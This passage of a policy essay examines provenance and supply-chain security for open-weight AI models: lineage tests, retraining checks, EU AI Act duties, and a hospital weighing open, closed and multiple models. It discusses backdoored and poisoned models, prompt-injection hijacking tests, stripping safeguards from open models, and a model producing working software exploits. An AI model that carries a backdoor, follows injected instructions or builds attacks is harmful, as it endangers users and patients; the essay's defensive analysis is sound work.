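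The list is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a model's parents, but Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that they provide no cryptographic proof that the record is true. (The proposal is an individual draft and has no official standing.)

Many records are also missing. More than half of the language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied on Hugging Face had no record of how they were derived from a parent model. The researchers trained a program to guess the missing entries from configuration files and tags. It identified the model's task correctly 91.3% of the time, and its guesses raised the number of traceable chains of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. Such guesses can help a user find gaps in a list, but an attacker can mislead the program with a false configuration file.

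A lineage test instead looks for evidence of the parent in the weights. Models fine-tuned from the same weights stay close to each other, so a simple comparison may already be informative. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a test that is harder to fool. They construct an artificial model with the weights

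*θ*Δ = *θ*₀ + *θ*ₚ − *θ*꜀,

where *θ*₀ are the parent's weights before any training, *θ*ₚ its final weights and *θ*꜀ those of the suspected child. If one weight started at 0.2, reached 0.9 in the parent and is 0.7 in the child, the artificial model gets 0.4. The test feeds chosen inputs to all three models and turns their responses into lists of numbers. For a true child, the parent's list should roughly equal the sum of the other two.

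Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models. But the relation is only a necessary condition, so a model that fails the test is probably not a child, while one that passes could still be something else. The test also needs the parent's weights from before training, which publishers rarely release. Shang and colleagues assume that the owner gives these weights to a trusted authority, so the method suits a legal dispute better than a routine download.

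A lineage test can expose a false claim that a model derives from Llama. A model that passes may still be unsafe, because an attacker can create a genuine derivative by fine-tuning a backdoor into Llama.

### Repeating the training

The strongest evidence of provenance comes from training the model again from the same data and code and getting the same result. This is practical for small models. Anyone with the Chiang Mai team's 713 images could repeat the fine-tuning of its classifier at little cost, but repeating the pretraining of the larger Apertus model would cost about $11 million in computing at DeepSeek's prices.

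A cheaper option is to repeat parts of the training. If the developer has saved 1,000 intermediate versions, a checker can resume training from one and see whether it produces the next. Repeating ten of these steps, chosen at random, costs about 1% of the full training run, or $110,000 for Apertus. If an attacker interfered with 100 of the 1,000 steps, ten checks have a 65% chance of including at least one of those steps, but the chance falls to 1% if the attacker interfered with only one.

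Training on different chips also gives slightly different weights, so the checker has to allow some deviation and could miss a small change within that range. An index dataset makes checking harder too, because much of the content it links to changes or disappears over the years.

Repeating a model's training and getting an identical result doesn't show that the model is safe. If the training data contain poisoned images, the second model will have the same backdoor as the first. When the data are open, other people can search for the poisoned images and retrain the model without any they find.

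### Why less training data is public

This kind of check has become possible for a smaller share of the models that people download. Longpre and colleagues had trained annotators record what developers had disclosed about 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, and weighted the results by downloads:

| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
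| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because the paper omits categories without a statistically significant change. Its text rounds the last figure in the top row down to 39%.)

These figures measure downloads, so they could fall even if no developer became more secretive. For example, a user who switches from Google's BERT, whose training data are known, to a Qwen model adds to the decline. Whether the decline comes from secrecy or from such switches, users can check less about the models they download.

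One explanation, from Longpre and colleagues, is that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become more valuable. A competitor that knows which data a developer chose, and in what proportions, can copy that selection without paying for the experiments that led to it.

Copyright is another likely reason developers withhold their training sources. Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed its sources in February 2023, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Authors cited the list when they sued Meta that July. Later the same month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available online data. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change, and Meta later won on the authors' main claim. Still, the legal risk is real, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over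 pirated books.

Privacy can be a sincere reason to keep a dataset secret, though it can also be an excuse. Web text contains names, addresses and medical details, and publishing a dataset spreads them further. A developer could partly solve this by publishing a hash of each document instead of the text. Researchers who had found a poisoned document could then check whether a model had trained on it. Copyright holders could check for their books in the same way, so a developer worried about lawsuits would still have a reason to refuse.

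### Who pays for checking

Most of the harm from a bad model falls on people who neither made it nor chose it, such as a clinic's patients. Suppose a thorough check costs $50,000 and finds 80% of alterations, and 1% of models have been altered. An undetected alteration costs the company using the model $500,000 and its customers another $10 million. The expected benefit of a check is then

to the company: 0.01 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $4,000,

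to everyone: 0.01 × 0.8 × $10.5 million = $84,000.

The company won't pay $50,000 for a check that saves it $4,000, even if the check would be worth the money to society. A publisher that gives its model away has even less reason to pay for one, because it loses no sales if the model harms somebody.

If a hundred companies use the same model, a single check is worth $400,000 to them together and costs each only $500 if they split it. A hundred separate checks would cost $5 million. Sharing the check therefore makes it worthwhile even if the companies ignore their customers' losses. But each company would still prefer the others to pay, so the hub is the natural place for shared checks.

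Hugging Face could not check every model this way, because checking two million models at $50,000 each would cost $100 billion. Checking only the 2,875 models examined by Longpre and colleagues, which account for about half of all downloads, would cost $144 million. The hub could do cheaper checks on the rest. The Coalition for Secure AI guide recommends that hubs verify signatures after each upload and reject models whose signatures are invalid or incomplete.

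Sharing one check also means that a single miss exposes all hundred companies in the example, and the check has a 20% chance of missing an alteration. Three independent checks of the same quality would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. Checkers tend to use similar tools, so their checks are unlikely to be fully independent, but even partly independent checks would help.

A valid signature can show that somebody else altered a file, but it can equally show that the publisher released a harmful version itself. The Coalition for Secure AI guide's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is therefore doubtful.

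### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts some of the cost on the developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The duties depend on the licence and on whether the model poses what the law calls systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ operations:

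| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under a free licence | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

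The exemption for free licences has conditions, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The exemption also removes the duty to inform companies that build on the model, and those companies may need the information most.

These rules took effect in August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

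The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received one because they had not published a training-content summary and had not taken part in informal talks. It dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, gives 24 August. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law. The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems.

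A training-content summary is too coarse for a security check. The Commission's template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not individual documents or their hashes. A user could learn from the summary that a model had trained on Common Crawl, but not whether the copy used contained 250 poisoned documents.

People who fine-tune a model rarely take on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's further training of V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as training V3, so another company doing the same work would have stayed well below the limit. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that if someone doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations. For a model with 8 billion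 weights, that allows training on nearly 700 billion tokens.

Unless the model poses systemic risk, those who do pass the threshold have to document only the computing and data they added, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Many users depend on the repackagers whose files Liu and Tsai could not rebuild, but these repackagers usually have none of a model provider's duties because quantizing a model takes almost no training.

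The clinic's fungus classifier is not a general-purpose model, because it only sorts pictures and its pretraining took roughly 10¹⁸ operations. The Act may instead treat it as a high-risk system if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Its builder would then have to take measures against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a July 2026 amendment postponed the start date for such products to 2 August 2028. The builder may get little help from its suppliers, because the Act exempts the makers of most free open-source components from assisting.

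### Guidance from NIST and CISA

US federal guidance covers the security checks more directly than the EU's training-content summary, but it is voluntary. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-218A, which supplements its secure software development guidance for AI. It recommends that developers verify the integrity, provenance and security of models and datasets before using them.

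The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance records, and warns of the expired-domain attack on index datasets and the timed edits to Wikipedia. It is not legally binding, but a customer can require the same checks in a contract.

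## Choosing between open, restricted and self-built models

How a user gets a model determines which checks they can make. Someone who has the weights can compare hashes and repeat a test on the same file a year later, but a customer who sends queries to a company's servers has to trust the company. Suppose a hospital wants software to summarise 200,000 patient records a year. The records are private, the budget is small, and a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill a patient.

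### Five arrangements for one hospital

Companies already do this kind of work with open models. Airbnb told US congressional investigators that a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen, running on servers in the United States, summarises about 250,000 customer cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The hospital needs fewer summaries than that in a year.

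If each record and its summary come to 5,000 tokens, the hospital processes a billion tokens a year. The table assumes that a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and that renting a graphics processor costs $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed for V3. The small model has around 30 billion weights and runs on one processor, while the large one has up to a trillion and needs eight.

| Arrangement | Computing cost | Where the records go | Who outside the hospital can change the model after testing |
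|---|---|---|---|
| Open download, small model | $18,000 a year | they stay | nobody |
| Open download, large model | $140,000 a year | they stay | nobody |
| Download after approval | the same as for open download | they stay | nobody |
| Closed model through a paid interface | $10,000 a year | to the provider | the provider |
| Own large model, at V3's published training cost | $5.6 million, then $140,000 a year | they stay | nobody |
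| Three unrelated small open models | $53,000 a year | they stay | nobody |

(To keep the records in the building, the hospital would have to buy the processors, so the rent is only a rough guide to its costs. Staff are extra.)

Open weights are therefore not necessarily cheaper. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a customer uses both through an interface, but that the congressional report behind this figure did not cover the cost of self-hosting. In the hospital example, the large open model costs 14 times as much as the closed one because the processors cost the same whether or not they are busy. The hospital would need to process 14 billion tokens a year to break even.

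Small models are the realistic open choice. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier.

When a download requires approval, the publisher asks who the user is before releasing the weights. This helps the hospital because the publisher can use its list of users to warn them about a fault. Approval is a weak barrier to misuse, since any approved user can pass the file on. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks about a week later.

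If the hospital trained its own model, it would no longer depend on suppliers for weights, but it would still need their data, because a model that writes fluent summaries needs far more text than a hospital has. A small self-built model makes sense only for a narrower job, such as sorting referral forms.

### Whether closed models are safer

One argument for closed models is that the provider can cut off abusers, and tests of open models support it. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Whoever runs the model can also remove its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House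 Select Committee on China, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, at a few thousand dollars. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

Hospitals are frequent targets of such attacks, but buying a closed model does not protect them, because attackers can still download an open one. The argument is relevant to developers deciding whether to release weights, not to hospitals choosing which model to use.

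Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against the July breach, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since a company with Hugging Face's engineers, unlike a hospital, can use a new defensive tool the same day.

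For the hospital's own security, the best evidence in favour of closed models concerns hijacking, in which text that a model reads, such as an email, contains instructions from an attacker. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used a program that kept searching for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open models, but not for as long as the closed US models. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on, as customers get them, whereas a hospital with an open model would have to add its own.

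The hospital can avoid much of this risk by limiting what the model can do. A summariser with no internet connection and no way to send messages cannot leak a record, even if a hidden instruction corrupts a summary.

A closed provider can also fix a fault for every customer at once, whereas developers rarely replace an open model once they have added it to a project. But anyone who gained control of the provider could alter the model for every customer just as quickly. Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, but they retire old versions, and customers can't verify that the model offered under a given name is unchanged because they have no file to compare with an earlier one.

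The hospital would also have to send its records to the provider. A contract, which privacy law usually requires, can forbid the provider to keep the records or train on them, but the hospital cannot see whether the provider complies. Fewer people can tamper with a closed model, so it is probably safer from attacks by strangers. For private records and a task that needs no tools, the small local model still looks like the better choice, provided someone at the hospital can maintain it.

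### What outsiders can inspect

Open models are hard to inspect, although supporters of openness often say that anyone can do it. Nobody can read 30 billion parameters and see what they do, and the training data are often missing.

Open weights let outsiders run tests under conditions they control. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers without querying Z.ai, and reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores. It warns that tests through a hosted service might give different results, especially on security. Any university with enough processors could run the same tests. For the closed US models, CAISI measured maximum ability on versions that are not available to the public and have some safeguards disabled.

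A test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also shows the difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the planned release of the model's weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests and had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

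Testers can miss problems they don't look for. CAISI found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, so a test in English alone would have missed the censorship. None of the GLM-5.2 tests checked for a hidden trigger.

### How far open models lag

A user who insists on open weights gives up some capability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its combined index the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By late November Epoch AI had not published a newer general estimate, but other measurements mostly show a longer lag:

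| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

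(The DeepSeek figure is from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking.)

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that outside hosts sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap in private tests. CAISI's scores show a similar contrast. On public graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 90.9%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 41.7% and Opus 4.8 got 60.7%.

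None of these tests involves summarising patient records, so the hospital has to compare the candidates itself. A lag of four to eight months may matter little to the hospital, because approving new medical software can easily take longer. The lag could grow, though, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the rule could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027.

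### Dependence on Chinese models

In August 2026, according to Uren, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This probably overstates their share of all use, because OpenRouter attracts people looking for models they can't easily get elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of usage partly for that reason. But the figure also excludes everyone who runs a model privately.

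The House Homeland Security Committee compares reliance on Chinese models to reliance on Huawei. Another House committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to remove than the equipment, because people can adapt and rename them and nobody keeps track of the copies. It also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that dependence gives the Chinese government leverage even if it never interferes with a model.

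Uren finds the House report vague about the actual risks and objects that any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. That is true, and none of the experiments on backdoors depended on where the model was developed. But the country of origin affects who could order a developer to insert a backdoor, because a government has more power over companies in its own country. The House report's foreword names no Chinese model with a confirmed backdoor.

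Official tests do not show a fixed difference between countries' models either. *Red Lines*, the CNAS report, cites a finding that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than US agents to follow malicious instructions. Less than a year after CAISI published that finding, GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack CAISI tried. A hospital would learn more from a test of the specific model than from the country its developer is based in.

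The companies that the committees questioned take precautions. DoorDash checks the hashes of model files, allows only safe formats and treats all model output as untrusted. According to IANS, Airbnb and DoorDash have no contracts with Chinese developers and have paid them nothing. The committees accept that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk that user data go to China.

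A ban may be a more immediate problem for the hospital than a backdoor. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. US policy counts health care as critical infrastructure, though it is unclear whether a summariser would be a sensitive function. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The makers of Cursor, a coding tool whose own model is derived from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, have told the committees that they plan to explore phasing out Chinese models. An American hospital could avoid the issue by starting with Meta's Muse Glimmer, if its summaries are good enough.

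China may restrict the supply of open-weight models. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists thresholds that include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights or a place among the world's top ten models. Epoch AI puts the training of Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the first threshold, but a strong model could still be covered because of its ranking. Exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

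The Ministry of Commerce says the controls are limited and would not cover access through interfaces and apps. This would be a poor arrangement for users with private data, who would lose the weights they can run at home and keep the service that sends their data to China. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, not as a decision to do so. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect basic models to remain free while the most capable ones face a security review. A small summariser would probably count as a basic model.

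Neither government can switch off a copy the hospital already has, which is an important difference from a closed service.

### Several models instead of one

The hospital could have three models summarise each record and keep a statement only if at least two summaries contain it. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a hidden alteration that makes it invent a diagnosis, and the chances are independent. An attacker then needs two altered models, and the chance of that is about

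3 × 0.01² = 0.03%,

compared with 1% for a single model. But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to 3%, and one is enough if the danger is malicious code in a model's files. Using several models therefore protects against false answers and makes theft of data more likely, unless the hospital isolates each model from the rest of its network.

Each model also needs its own check. A thorough check costs $50,000 in the earlier example, so checking three models costs $150,000, nearly three times as much as the computing.

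Two models' ordinary errors overlap more than independent alterations would. Suppose each model leaves an important fact out of 1% of summaries, or 2,000 a year, and a nurse checks every record where one model mentions a fact that the other omits. If the errors are independent, both models miss the same fact in only 20 records. If the second model misses 40% of what the first one misses, both miss the same fact in 800 records. The nurse would then also have 2,400 disagreements to settle, which would take 200 hours a year at five minutes each.

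A customer can't easily tell in advance how much two models have in common. Cursor's model, for example, is derived from Kimi K2.5. Separate base models can be related too. US companies accuse several Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission, and Moonshot denies that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from this. Where the accusation is true, a Chinese and an American model may share some mistakes even though they share no weights.

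The hospital can diversify more cheaply by testing a second model from another developer and storing it as a spare, to be used only if the first one fails or becomes illegal. The spare doesn't help catch wrong answers, but it avoids most of the delay that DoorDash expects and adds almost no computing cost.

### Public money for shared security

Ordinary software also suffers when each user leaves security checks to others. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in it in 2014. Technology companies then set up a fund for such projects, and since 2022 the German government has paid maintainers of widely used open-source software through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency.

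The House committees propose a "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The initiative would also give developers lawful access to leading American models for training. It is mainly industrial policy, since it would pay for new American models and not for checks on the ones people already use. The shared evaluation facilities could be used for both new and existing models.

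Checking the most popular models on Hugging Face would cost $144 million by the earlier estimate, about 3% of what Congress set aside to replace Chinese network equipment. The price per check is only an assumption, and checking would have to continue indefinitely as the popular models change. Even at several times the estimated cost, it would be much cheaper than a forced replacement.

*Red Lines* proposes that the US Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The joint test of Kimi K3 took a week and covered only hacking, so a three-day assessment would be shallow. The proposal also leaves out American and European models, which can have the same faults.

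Public evaluators have their own interests. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but it still reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which favoured a Chinese company. Joint tests by several countries, like the one by the British and American institutes, make bias less likely. The countries could also publish the hash of every file they test, so that a hospital could confirm it is running the same file.
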